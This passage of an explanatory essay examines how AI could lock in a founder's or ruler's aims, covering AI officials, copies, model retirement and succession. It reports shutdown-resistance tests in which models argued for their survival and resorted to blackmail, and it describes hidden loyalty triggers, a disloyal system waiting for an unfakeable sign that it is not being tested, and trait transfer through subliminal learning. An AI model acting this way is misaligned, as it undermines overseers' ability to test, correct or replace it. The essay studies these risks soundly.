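The founder would begin by recording what he wants in enough detail to settle questions he never considered. Writing is a poor way to do this. The Bible, for example, still influences the world, but nobody can find out what its writers would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology. An AI system could spend months asking the founder about unusual cases and learn the purpose behind each instruction. It could also store a large amount of data about him and use it to predict what he would have said. A more speculative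 method is whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain.

The AI system would then have to pursue the founder's goals. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think the founder could manage with an easier kind of alignment than AI companies need. His system would only have to be about as capable as a person. If his institution could ban rival systems, it could also use slow and expensive methods to check its own.

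The system also would not have to share the founder's values exactly. In the earlier example, each human successor kept 90 per cent of the founder's remaining aims, which left 73 per cent after three handovers. An AI system that captured only 80 per cent of his aims but never lost any of them would have preserved more by that point.

AI officials have to learn new things to do their jobs, and learning might change their goals. The institution would therefore keep an untouched copy of the original system. When a decision was important or the founder's wishes were unclear, officials would run the copy, give it the relevant facts and follow its ruling. They could also run several copies, present the facts to each in a different order and have them discuss the case. In routine work, the institution would often reset its AI officials to an earlier, tested state. Where a job required long experience,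 less experienced copies would check the results.

Engineers could test an AI official's loyalty by putting it through thousands of simulated crises, but they could not simulate everything. A disloyal system might wait for a signal that its testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to have factorised. The system could easily check the factors, and correct ones would show that the situation was real. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system closely whenever it receives such an input, and developing tools that reveal its goals from its internal computations.

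Finally, the institution would store copies of everything it needed in many places. To avoid being overthrown, it would have loyal AI systems do all the essential work and watch the population closely enough to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or forming a rival power.

The most extreme version would assign one AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's economic output. But they report that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A decade of such declines would cut the annual cost to between about $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion. They also expect AGI to make computing cheaper and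 the world richer, and they doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone so closely.

### How confident Finnveden and colleagues are

They are more confident about some parts of the plan than others:

| Part of the plan | Their view |
|---|---|
| Storing detailed aims without losing information | Seems solid |
| Building AI systems that share the aims | Less certain, but probably achievable with enough time and effort |
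| Keeping the aims from drifting | Less certain, but more likely than not |
| Preventing others from disrupting the institution | Seems solid if it already dominates the world |
| Lasting millions of years on Earth | Especially confident |
| Lasting trillions of years | More likely than not to be possible, leaving aside interference by aliens |

These judgements address only whether someone could build such an institution. Finnveden and colleagues say that perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution they could not later change. Their estimates for the longest periods assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself, so a single dictator would first have to conquer or persuade the rest of the world.

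They are especially confident about millions of years partly because a society could stagnate. If it gave up economic growth and new technology, it would meet few new questions, so its AI systems would need to learn very little. Most founders would presumably want more than this, and a country that stopped developing while its rivals carried on would probably not survive long.

The founder would not need a perfect plan from the start. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses the time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. If the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, it has about a 48 per cent chance of surviving the first seven, which cover 1,270 years. If every period lasted only 10 years, it would have to survive 127 of them to last as long, and its chance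 would be about one in 650,000. So the argument depends on the government becoming much more secure each time. Past rulers have often used their power to get more of it, but none has kept up this rate of improvement for long.

### An AI-enforced constitution and a copied Stalin

MacAskill applies the plan to a constitution. The leaders of a dominant country could build an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. The AGI might run the country directly, or every police and military robot might obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's armed AI systems were bound by it.

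He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the US constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. But in 1791 Hamilton argued that the constitution allowed Congress to create a national bank, and Madison argued that it did not. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating one, because he thought that years of practice and public acceptance had settled the question. An AI copy of Madison made in 1791 would have struck down that law.

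In MacAskill's other example, Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s, or trains an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army is then a copy of Stalin. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to doubt this. People want things for themselves, so copies of the same person could come into conflict. Stalin wanted to rule, and he had many of his colleagues killed because he suspected them of plotting. A government of accurate copies would contain thousands of men who each wanted to rule and suspected all the others. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the copies care more about the original Stalin's programme than about their own power, and the copies would then no longer be close imitations. Finnveden and colleagues think a newly designed AI system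 would probably be easier to control than a copied human mind.

### What extra copies protect

Storage is the most reliable part of the plan. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of the founder's system, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption every year. Once a year, engineers compare the copies and restore the version that most of them share. This fails only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, at least three would have to be corrupted, and the probability falls to about 0.001 per cent.

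| Copies | Chance of failure in one year | Chance of failure within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.03% |

Engineers already have a more efficient method than storing several complete copies of a file. Error-correcting codes add a small amount of extra data that a computer can use to detect and repair damage. Redundancy can also protect a calculation as it runs, since several machines can perform each step and accept the most common result.

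This assumes errors in the copies are independent. Keeping copies on different continents protects them from a fire or an earthquake, but not from an engineer who has access to them all. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year that a disloyal insider or a faulty update altered every copy at once, the chance of it happening within 1,000 years would be 63 per cent, however many copies the institution kept.

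Storing an AI system perfectly keeps its file unchanged, but doesn't guarantee that it will carry out the founder's wishes. If the engineers misunderstood the founder when they trained the system, every copy will contain the same mistake. Identical copies may also produce different interpretations of the founder's wishes if officials give them different facts. And the living can ignore a perfectly preserved system, just as the Soviet leaders ignored Lenin's letter even though it was legible.

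### When the living disagree with the dead

In February 1977, five months after Mao died, China's main newspapers announced that the party would uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. Hua Guofeng supported the policy because his claim to lead rested on Mao's choice of him. Deng Xiaoping's allies replied with a slogan Mao had used, "seek truth from facts". They argued that loyalty to Mao meant judging his policies by their results, and by the end of 1978 they had won.

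An AI imitation of Mao could have announced that Deng was wrong. This might have helped Hua, because Deng also relied on Mao's words. But Deng had the support of much of the army and many senior officials who had suffered in the Cultural Revolution. His supporters could have said that the system was faulty, or that Hua had tampered with it, and switched it off. An AI system that only gives advice can't force a leader's successors to follow it.

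Successors also have more reason to override a dead leader than a living one. He can no longer reward or punish them, and any benefits of his programme may have gone to people who are now dead too. They may still find his AI system useful, because it lets them claim his authority for what they already want to do, but they will be tempted to stop using it as soon as it conflicts with their plans.

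The founder could avoid this by giving the AI system control of the army and police, as MacAskill suggests. But if he did this while he was alive and kept no way to overrule the system, he could not correct its mistakes or act on a change of mind. That would be reckless with current technology, because OpenAI's most advanced model could not reliably stay within its authority in tests this year.

If the leader did keep a way to overrule the AI, someone else might get hold of it when he died. He could have it expire at his death, but then the system would need a reliable way to detect that death. His family or bodyguards might hide his death to keep giving orders in his name, or a rival might fake evidence of it while he was still alive. These problems may have solutions, such as requiring several people to confirm a death, but each would give some living people influence over a system meant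 to operate without them.

A founder might also want to leave some things open to change. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could resist every source of change except those its founders approved of, such as a democratic vote. Living people would then make most of the decisions, under a voting procedure that the founders had chosen to protect.

### Questions the founder never considered

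A freshly started copy would know nothing about events since its creation. Before a copy of Madison could rule on whether the police may search a mobile phone, somebody would have to explain phones, modern policing and more than two centuries of history. Whoever wrote the explanation could influence the ruling. An official who wanted more searches might begin with a terrorist attack, while an opponent might begin with the British customs searches that angered American colonists.

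Finnveden and colleagues would give different copies of the AI different summaries of a case and compare their rulings. If the copies agree, the order and wording of the facts probably did not matter. But they could also agree because they all inherited a blind spot from the original system. Suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case. A majority of five will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if the errors all come from the same misunderstanding.

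It can also be hard to tell an error from a sensible response to new facts. One test is to describe the better-informed copy's conclusion to a copy that knows less, and ask that copy whether the conclusion breaks a rule the founder never wanted broken. The test would catch an AI official that had abandoned the founder's religion, for instance, but it might also reject Madison's change of mind about the bank, since the younger Madison could easily have seen it as a betrayal.

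If the copies still could not agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that was clearly not disastrous and avoid the subject from then on. It could even forbid its systems to consider certain arguments or technologies. Finnveden and colleagues think a set of values could survive in this way even if careful thought would have shown that it was incoherent. But the institution would also ignore some real problems. For example, a ban on discussing whether the founder's farming policy had failed would protect the policy but could also prolong a famine.

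### Systems that learn and systems that forget

Nobody knows how much an advanced AI system's goals would drift as it learned. The risk would be small if engineers could store its goals separately from its knowledge of the world, because they could then update the knowledge without changing the goals. Human values do not seem to work like this, because they are tied to habits, feelings and beliefs and change with them. Finnveden and colleagues think the same could be true of AGI.

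Humans also change their values because they get hungry, grow old and want their neighbours' approval. An AI system might not share these influences, and developers could presumably leave some of them out. But most goals refer to things in the world, and the system's understanding of those things may change. A system told to protect "the family" or "the nation" would have to decide what counts as one after centuries of migration and new ways of having children.

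Frequent resets would limit drift but also erase experience. An AI official reset to its original state every six months would resemble the officers in Vietnam and Afghanistan who left just as they had begun to understand the place. It could leave notes for the next version, which could read far more of them than an incoming officer could. But the notes would contain its judgements as well as facts, so they could pass on the drift that the reset was supposed to remove.

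The institution could keep experienced systems in jobs that need local knowledge and have unchanged systems approve their decisions. This might work well for bank loans or bridge designs, which a supervisor can check. A supervisor who has never met a foreign minister would find it much harder to check a diplomat's judgement that the minister is bluffing.

### Rivals with lasting aims of their own

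Keeping copies of the founder's AI system in many places would not protect an ordinary country from invasion. Its enemies would have AI systems too, and they could destroy its factories and capture its data centres. Even if a copy survived in a bunker, it would have no army to command.

*AGI and Lock-in* deals with this by assuming that the institution already dominates the world. Even then, its authors are unsure about cybersecurity, because a world run from one centre might be vulnerable to a single attack that could not have spread across separate states.

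MacAskill thinks lasting aims could survive without world domination if technology made defence much easier than attack, because each power could then hold its territory indefinitely. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his essay, asks what would happen if several undying institutions with conflicting values fought one another, and suspects that natural selection would decide the outcome. If so, the institutions best at competing would survive. That might favour a founder who cared most about winning over one who told his AI system never to lie to foreigners, since such a rule could lead to the system's defeat.

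### Which version of the founder to keep

Engineers building an AI to carry out Mao's wishes would have had to choose which recordings of him to use, and a difference of a few months could have greatly changed how the system treated critics. In the spring of 1957 he was encouraging people to criticise the party. That summer he launched a campaign against those who had done so, and hundreds of thousands of people lost their jobs or went to labour camps. Historians still disagree about whether he changed his mind or had set a trap.

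Public statements are also a poor guide to what a ruler wants. The 1936 Soviet constitution, known as the Stalin constitution, promised freedom of speech and of the press. An AI system trained on Stalin's published writings might have concluded that he wanted to allow both. A more accurate system would need his private orders and conversations, and he would have to trust its builders with them.

Even an honest founder may not know what he wants in situations he has never faced. If an AI system interviewed him about 10,000 imaginary cases, some of his answers would contradict others. The system could point out the contradictions and ask him to resolve them, but his answers might depend on his mood or on how it worded the question. The resulting account of his wishes would be partly his and partly the work of whoever designed the interview. He might still prefer the system to an heir, since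 heirs also misunderstand instructions and have their own ambitions.

### AI doubles at work

Panasonic has already built an AI imitation of its founder, Konosuke Matsushita, who died in 1989 and is still called the "god of management" in Japanese business. The Japan Times (2024) reports that the company developed it with the Matsuo Institute, using his writings, speeches and more than 3,000 voice recordings. Panasonic said it did this because fewer and fewer people remained whom Matsushita had trained himself. Any organization eventually loses this kind of personal knowledge after its founder leaves.

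*Japan's 'God of Management' Comes Back to Life as AI Model* (Duan, 2024) reports that Panasonic also wanted the system to help make business decisions. Panasonic's living managers would still make the decisions, because they choose what to ask the system and can ignore its answers.

Most other doubles imitate living leaders who have too little time. Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg for its 79,000 employees to consult. Meta is training it on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and thoughts on strategy, according to Small's *Mark Zuckerberg Can’t Sit Down and Talk to All 79,000 Meta Employees* (2026). The restaurant group Toridoll has made a similar system based on its founder and president, Takaya Awata. News On Japan's *Marugame Seimen Introduces President AI* says the company now has about 7,000 employees and 1,200 restaurants.

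More than 1,000 employees at Circle, a company that issues digital currency, can test ideas on an AI version of its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, before taking them to him. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reports that Allaire built it from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages. The chief marketing officer of Wasabi, a data storage company, sent a video of his avatar to present at a board meeting he could not attend. A start-up called Sensay plans to make AI versions of departing employees, which would stay on as a kind of consultant.

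These systems advise, draft and present. None of the companies appears to have let one hire or fire people or spend money on its own authority. Some people do not even want to talk to them. When Lou Shipley, who teaches at Harvard Business School, offered students meetings with his AI double, they wanted to meet him instead.

Armstrong (2026), in *Should you build an AI clone of your CEO?*, argues that a company that clones its boss also copies the boss's mistakes. A living boss can notice a mistake and correct the clone. The Straits Times' *The CEO chatbot era is coming* warns that executives who rely on AI may stop walking around and listening to their staff. A clone of a dead founder could learn about the company only from what employees chose to tell it.

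An AI system may soon have more power over a company without imitating anyone. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) describes the start-up Skyfall AI's plan to buy a company and give an AI system real authority to double the company's revenue. Skyfall would own the company, so it could presumably take that authority back.

AI doubles of politicians have had no more authority than those of executives. In August 2025 the British MP Mark Sewards introduced an AI version of himself that could answer constituents' questions and pass messages to his office, but could not vote in Parliament. In January 2024 an AI video showed M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu who had died in 2018, praising his son's leadership of the state. Living people chose the words, so the video followed his heirs' wishes, though he might well have approved.

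### How closely AI can imitate a person

The best-known test of AI imitation involved ordinary people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer a long survey as that person would. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, because people do not always answer the same question in the same way. The model predicted their answers 85 per cent as accurately as they reproduced their own. It was less accurate at predicting their behaviour in economic games, which are closer to the decisions a leader has to make.

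A model can also score well while capturing little about a particular person. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) compared people with their AI "digital twins" in 19 studies. The twins' answers were about 75 per cent accurate, but a model given only basic facts such as age and sex did just as well. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Detailed personal information improved the correlation, so the twins captured something about the individuals, but most of their accuracy came from general patterns in how people answer.

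This would be a serious weakness in a copy of a ruler. An AI copy of Deng Xiaoping that gave the answers of a typical Chinese official of the 1970s might have been right about most questions and wrong about market reform. Newer models may imitate people better, and a ruler could provide much more material than a two-hour interview. But survey answers have no consequences, unlike decisions in a crisis, and nobody has shown that a model can reliably predict what a particular leader would do in one.

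A model must also stay in character. In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues found that two popular models, now several generations old, began to drift from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. In January 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues reported that more recent models still sometimes slipped out of their usual character, especially when a user was emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on its own nature. The researchers reduced the problem by keeping certain patterns of activity inside the model within a normal range.

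Lu and colleagues studied the models' usual character as helpful assistants, and keeping up a particular person's character for years could be harder. Starting a fresh copy, as Finnveden and colleagues propose, would undo any drift that built up during a conversation, but it would not make the original imitation more accurate. Toridoll can check its system by asking Awata what he would have said, while Panasonic can compare its version of Matsushita only with the records he left, which don't cover most of the decisions the company now faces.

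## How AI systems are replaced and who inherits control of them

A founder who entrusted his wishes to one of today's AI models would probably still be alive when its developer retired it. Developers can store a model's weights indefinitely, but they seldom keep a model in full service for more than about two years.

### How long models stay in use

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists when the company stopped, or will stop, serving each of its models. OpenAI publishes a similar list.

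| Model | Released | Retired | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
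| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 21 months |

By comparison, European kings who inherited by seniority, the least secure group in Kokkonen and Sundell's study, reigned for an average of nine years.

AI models lose the lead in capability even faster than they are retired. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests into one index of how capable language models are. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had led it by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so some of these changes meant little.

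A model's retirement is also less final than a person's death. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying subscribers can still use that model, although it has formally retired. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o left the ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026 but stayed available to software developers. OpenAI had first removed it from the app in August 2025, but brought it back within days because users complained.

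### Why exact copies get replaced anyway

Competition is the main reason to replace AI systems. A ruler could keep the same model running his intelligence service for 30 years, but his enemies would by then be using models 30 years newer. He could safely keep the old model only if he had no serious rivals, which is why Finnveden and colleagues assume that a lasting institution already dominates the world.

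Running costs matter more to companies than they would to a ruler. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public rise roughly in proportion to the number of models, so it retires old ones to make room for new ones. A ruler who wanted only one model would not have this problem, but would still give up whatever a newer model could do with the same chips.

Hardware is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome. Chips wear out, and their replacements may need new software to run an old model. But engineers can write that software, just as hobbyists have written programs that run 1980s video games on modern computers.

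Security is harder, because an enemy who steals a copy of a model can test millions of inputs on it in private until he finds one that makes it open a gate or ignore an intruder. The same input would probably work on every other copy. A model that never changes can't learn from being tricked, as a human guard can. Engineers could retrain it, but then it would no longer be an exact copy. They could also surround it with programs that block known tricks, but they would have to keep updating those programs.

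A government that rents its AI may have no choice about replacing it. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models, but less if there are safety or legal concerns. A ruler whose officials were all copies of one rented model would have to replace his entire civil service when the company retired that model.

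If an institution replaced its AI model every 14 months, it would go through about 86 models in a century. In the earlier example, four human handovers in a century preserved 66 per cent of the founder's aims. To preserve as much, an AI institution would have to keep about 99.5 per cent of the remaining aims at each replacement. Developers are replacing models quickly because AI is improving quickly, so this pace may not last if progress slows.

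### What one model passes to the next

A developer can give a new model the same written instructions as the old one and much of the same training data. It can also use the old model to help train the new one. Anthropic reports that Claude uses its constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and that the company can use the conversations and rankings to train future versions.

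Having each AI model train its successor by ranking answers against a written constitution could preserve the system's aims very well, since the text can be copied exactly and the old model has already learned to apply it. But small misreadings could also build up. Suppose the constitution requires frankness, and the current model ranks a slightly evasive answer above a blunt one. The next model learns from that ranking and may tolerate a little more evasion when it ranks answers for its own successor. After ten generations the model could be quite evasive, even though nobody had changed the constitution. The developer could prevent this by having people check each new model against the text, much as some Franciscans returned to their founder's rule.

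The developer may also change the text. Anthropic's current constitution replaced a much shorter one from 2023, so at present Claude's aims probably change more because the company changes its mind than because of errors in copying them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also pass on traits that nobody meant them to pass on. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this in *Subliminal Learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers. They use the remaining lists to train a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, and then ask the student about its favourite animal.

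In the best-known experiment, the student named owls about 12 per cent of the time before training on the numbers and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Someone inspecting the training data would have seen only lists of numbers.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. Telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student model that learns to produce the same numbers acquires roughly the same shift, which makes it favour cats too. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, its students did not pick up the preference. A different model represents cats differently, so the same numbers would not push it in the same direction. This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that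 the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a model made by another company.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on to the model instead of the original weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually disappeared when the student's instructions during the test differed from those used in training. One student mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when the instructions matched, but in only 13 per cent when the researchers left the instructions out. Before training, the figure was 9 per cent.

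But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect when they trained all the weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. Between two different families of models, the figures were 14 per cent and 2.5 points. The models were very small, so the results may not apply to the large ones that companies sell.

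Traits that matter more to a government than a fondness for owls can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers did this for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's. In another experiment, the teacher cheated in every game against a chess program. Its students tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the same model without the training.

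In all these experiments the teacher and student started as the same model, and the students never matched the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues describe their work as showing that such transfer can happen, not how often it does. Some of the transfer also required the student to learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next words, as well as the words it chose. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) points out that learning from all of a teacher's probabilities gives the student more information through which traits can pass.

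A founder could not rely on this effect to preserve his aims, because nobody can yet control which traits pass from one model to the next. The effect is more useful to someone who wants to corrupt an institution. The French experiment is a harmless version of a secret loyalty, since the student model behaves normally until a particular word appears. If an engineer planted a real secret loyalty in one model, it might survive in a successor trained on that model's innocent-looking work. The ruler would be safer building each new model from scratch, but he would lose some of the continuity he wanted.

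### Models that act to avoid replacement

A human leader may refuse to leave office, and AI models have sometimes resisted being replaced in tests. Anthropic's 2025 commitments describe fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 learned that the company was about to take it offline and replace it. The model argued for its continued existence, especially if the new model did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, such as making its case to people, but it sometimes did seriously harmful things when the scenario left it no such option.

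*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers by giving them control of the email account at an invented company. When the emails revealed both a plan to replace the model and compromising information about the executive responsible, most of the models used blackmail in at least some runs.

The researchers designed these scenarios to leave the model few alternatives, and they put the compromising information where the model was bound to find it. In practice, employees and AI systems seldom face such a limited choice. When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no case of this behaviour outside tests. Some models may also have recognised that the scenario was fictional and played along, although Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much more often when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real.

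Actual retirements have gone more quietly. Anthropic now interviews models before it retires them. Claude Opus 3 described itself as at peace with its retirement, and Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral. The company warns that the interview setting can bias the answers, so they are weak evidence about what a model would do if it had the power to stay in use.

A model that tried to stay in place would have an unusual advantage over a human incumbent, because it may be helping to train its successor. It could favour answers that reflected its own aims without openly refusing to be replaced. Nobody has shown a model doing this deliberately in a real company, but the possibility is a good reason for developers not to let an outgoing model be the only judge of the next one.

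### Whether old systems decay

The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason why even an institution with no rivals might need to replace its AI. Large programs become harder to change as they age, because each new feature has to work with everything added before it. Engineers call this software rot. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by computer copies of human brains, Hanson suggests that minds may have the same problem. The copies would never age physically, but they would become less flexible with experience, and employers would eventually replace them with younger copies. He thinks large organisations decay in a similar way as they accumulate rules and habits.

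The number of things that can go wrong in a program grows faster than the program itself. A program with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that might interfere (100 × 99 ÷ 2), and one with 200 parts has 19,900. Most pairs never interact, but a programmer who changes one part may not know which pairs do.

This applies to the thousands of programs through which a model would collect taxes or command troops, and possibly to a model that keeps learning, but not to a model's stored weights, since nobody is adding anything to them.

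The obvious reply to Hanson is that AI could rebuild old systems cheaply. Organisations put up with software rot mostly because rewriting a large program is slow and expensive, which is why New Jersey was still using COBOL in 2020. An AI system might read the old program, write a clean replacement and compare their outputs on millions of past cases. This is much more plausible now that AI writes most of the new code at some companies.

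Rebuilding would still be risky because past cases do not cover every situation. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system after extensive preparation, and up to 1.9 million people could not get into their accounts. An old government system may contain thousands of exceptions that nobody wrote down, including a few that mattered to the founder.

Even a perfect rebuild would produce a new system, so cheap rebuilding fixes decay by making replacement more frequent. A founder who wanted his aims to last would have to record them outside the programs that carried them out and make sure each new version followed that record.

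### When the only controller dies

People must decide when to replace an AI system and what to replace it with, and those people die too. If a ruler with sole authority over the AI systems that run his country's army, police and tax offices dies suddenly, what happens next depends on what he arranged.

If a ruler has told his AI systems to obey his daughter once they confirm his death, she could take control within minutes. No general could challenge her, because the generals would have no troops of their own. There would be no succession struggle, at least after his death.

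Before his death, however, the ruler would face a harsher version of the dilemma of other autocrats, because his daughter could take power without a following as soon as he died. He could try to protect himself by arranging for her to be disinherited if he died violently, but her rivals would then have a reason to murder him.

The ruler could split the password among several people so that no one person could use it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this. The password is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and find the password, but one person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require three people, the ruler would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

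ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, adopted a scheme of this kind in 2010. It divided access to a backup of its most important security key among seven people from different countries, any five of whom could together restore the key.

The ruler would have to decide how many people must agree. Suppose he chooses five, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of betraying him while he is alive and a 10 per cent chance of being dead or missing when he dies.

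| People needed, out of five | Chance that enough betray him | Chance that too few remain after his death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five seems a sensible compromise, though in practice the risks would not be independent, because the five might all know one another or be at the same meeting when a bomb went off.

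After the ruler's death, any three of the five could take control and shut out the other two. They might bargain hard over who would be among the three, and someone left out could try to break up the group with a better offer. The most dangerous moment would be when three people combined their points, because whoever was at the keyboard might change the password and lock out their two partners. The ruler could avoid this by requiring three approvals for every major order, not just the first. His country would then have a council instead of a new dictator, and the council would need its own rules for replacing members who died.

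Gerald Cotten, who ran the Canadian cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX, died in December 2018. The company said that only he had known the passwords to most of its customers' funds, and he had made no provision for passing them on. Investigators later found that Cotten had already lost most of the money through fraud, so his death mostly hid existing losses. But even an honest founder who was the only one with the passwords could have locked everyone out by dying.

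An AI government might keep running after its controller died, collecting taxes and guarding the borders under his last orders while refusing commands from everybody else. Power would then pass to anyone who could regain access. This might be the engineers who maintained the software, the people who held the data centres, or the company that built the model, if it had kept a way in. If the company was foreign, its own government might decide who ruled. The systems might also defend the data centres against all of these groups, and against a successor with a valid legal claim.

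### When the contest becomes fiercer

AI would make a succession struggle fiercer if nobody had a clear claim and the winner got everything at once. After Alexander the Great died, Ptolemy could lose the contest for the empire and still keep Egypt, because he had an army there. A general whose army consisted of AI systems would lose all of it once someone else obtained the password that controlled them.

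In a model by Gordon Tullock, who also studied how autocrats choose heirs, two rivals compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of their total spending. If both choose the amount that is best for them, each spends a quarter of the difference between what the winner and the loser get.

Suppose two rivals are competing for control of a country, which is worth 100 to each. If the loser can keep a province worth 40, the difference between winning and losing is 60, and each rival spends a quarter of that, or 15. If the winner's AI takes everything, the difference is 100 and each spends 25. If the winner would also kill the loser, and each rival counts death as a loss of 100, the difference is 200 and each spends 50, so together they spend the whole value of the prize. Some of this spending might go to bribes or hacking, but some would go to violence.

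Such a contest might also be very short, because a rival who obtained the password to the AI system could win in an afternoon. Alexander's generals fought for about 40 years because no victory gave any of them control of the others' soldiers. A ruler could lower the stakes by giving different people control of separate AI systems, for instance one for the army and one for the police. But a civil war requires separate forces under separate commanders, so this would replace a quick, fierce contest with the chance of a long one.

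### Who would take over Anthropic

No AI company has published anything like a plan to pass on control of its AI systems by password when its leader dies, but some have explained who chooses their leaders. If Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, died, its board of directors would appoint his successor. The board itself is chosen in a more unusual way.

In 2023 Anthropic published a description of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, a number that was to grow to a majority of the board within four years. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, and the directors choose the chief executive. As in the Catholic Church, the rules specify who selects the next leaders but leave the choice to them.

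Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In its 2023 description, Anthropic did not give the percentages required, but said they would rise as the trust's power grew.

The arrangement also leaves open who can actually use the most powerful models, because it determines only who has legal authority. Anthropic has tried to connect the two by training Claude to recognise the company's official procedures. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks it to give those procedures the final say on safety when different people's instructions conflict. Anthropic also asks Claude to stop helping if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation. Claude is therefore supposed to be loyal to an office rather than to Amodei or any other individual.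 But a copy of Claude can judge what is official only from the information it receives, and during a struggle inside the company, each side might try to control that information.

OpenAI's board had clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on a Friday in November 2023. By the following Monday, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The employees could overrule the directors because OpenAI was worth little without its staff. If AI had been able to do most of their work, the directors could have ignored the letter, and the outcome might have depended on who controlled the models that weekend.

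## Rules that force turnover, and how they could apply to AI

OpenAI's board removed a leader at a time it chose, but the removal did not last. Many institutions instead set rules in advance for when people must give up power. If rulers stopped ageing, or handed their work to AI systems that never retire, such rules would have to force some of the turnover that death causes now.

### Term limits

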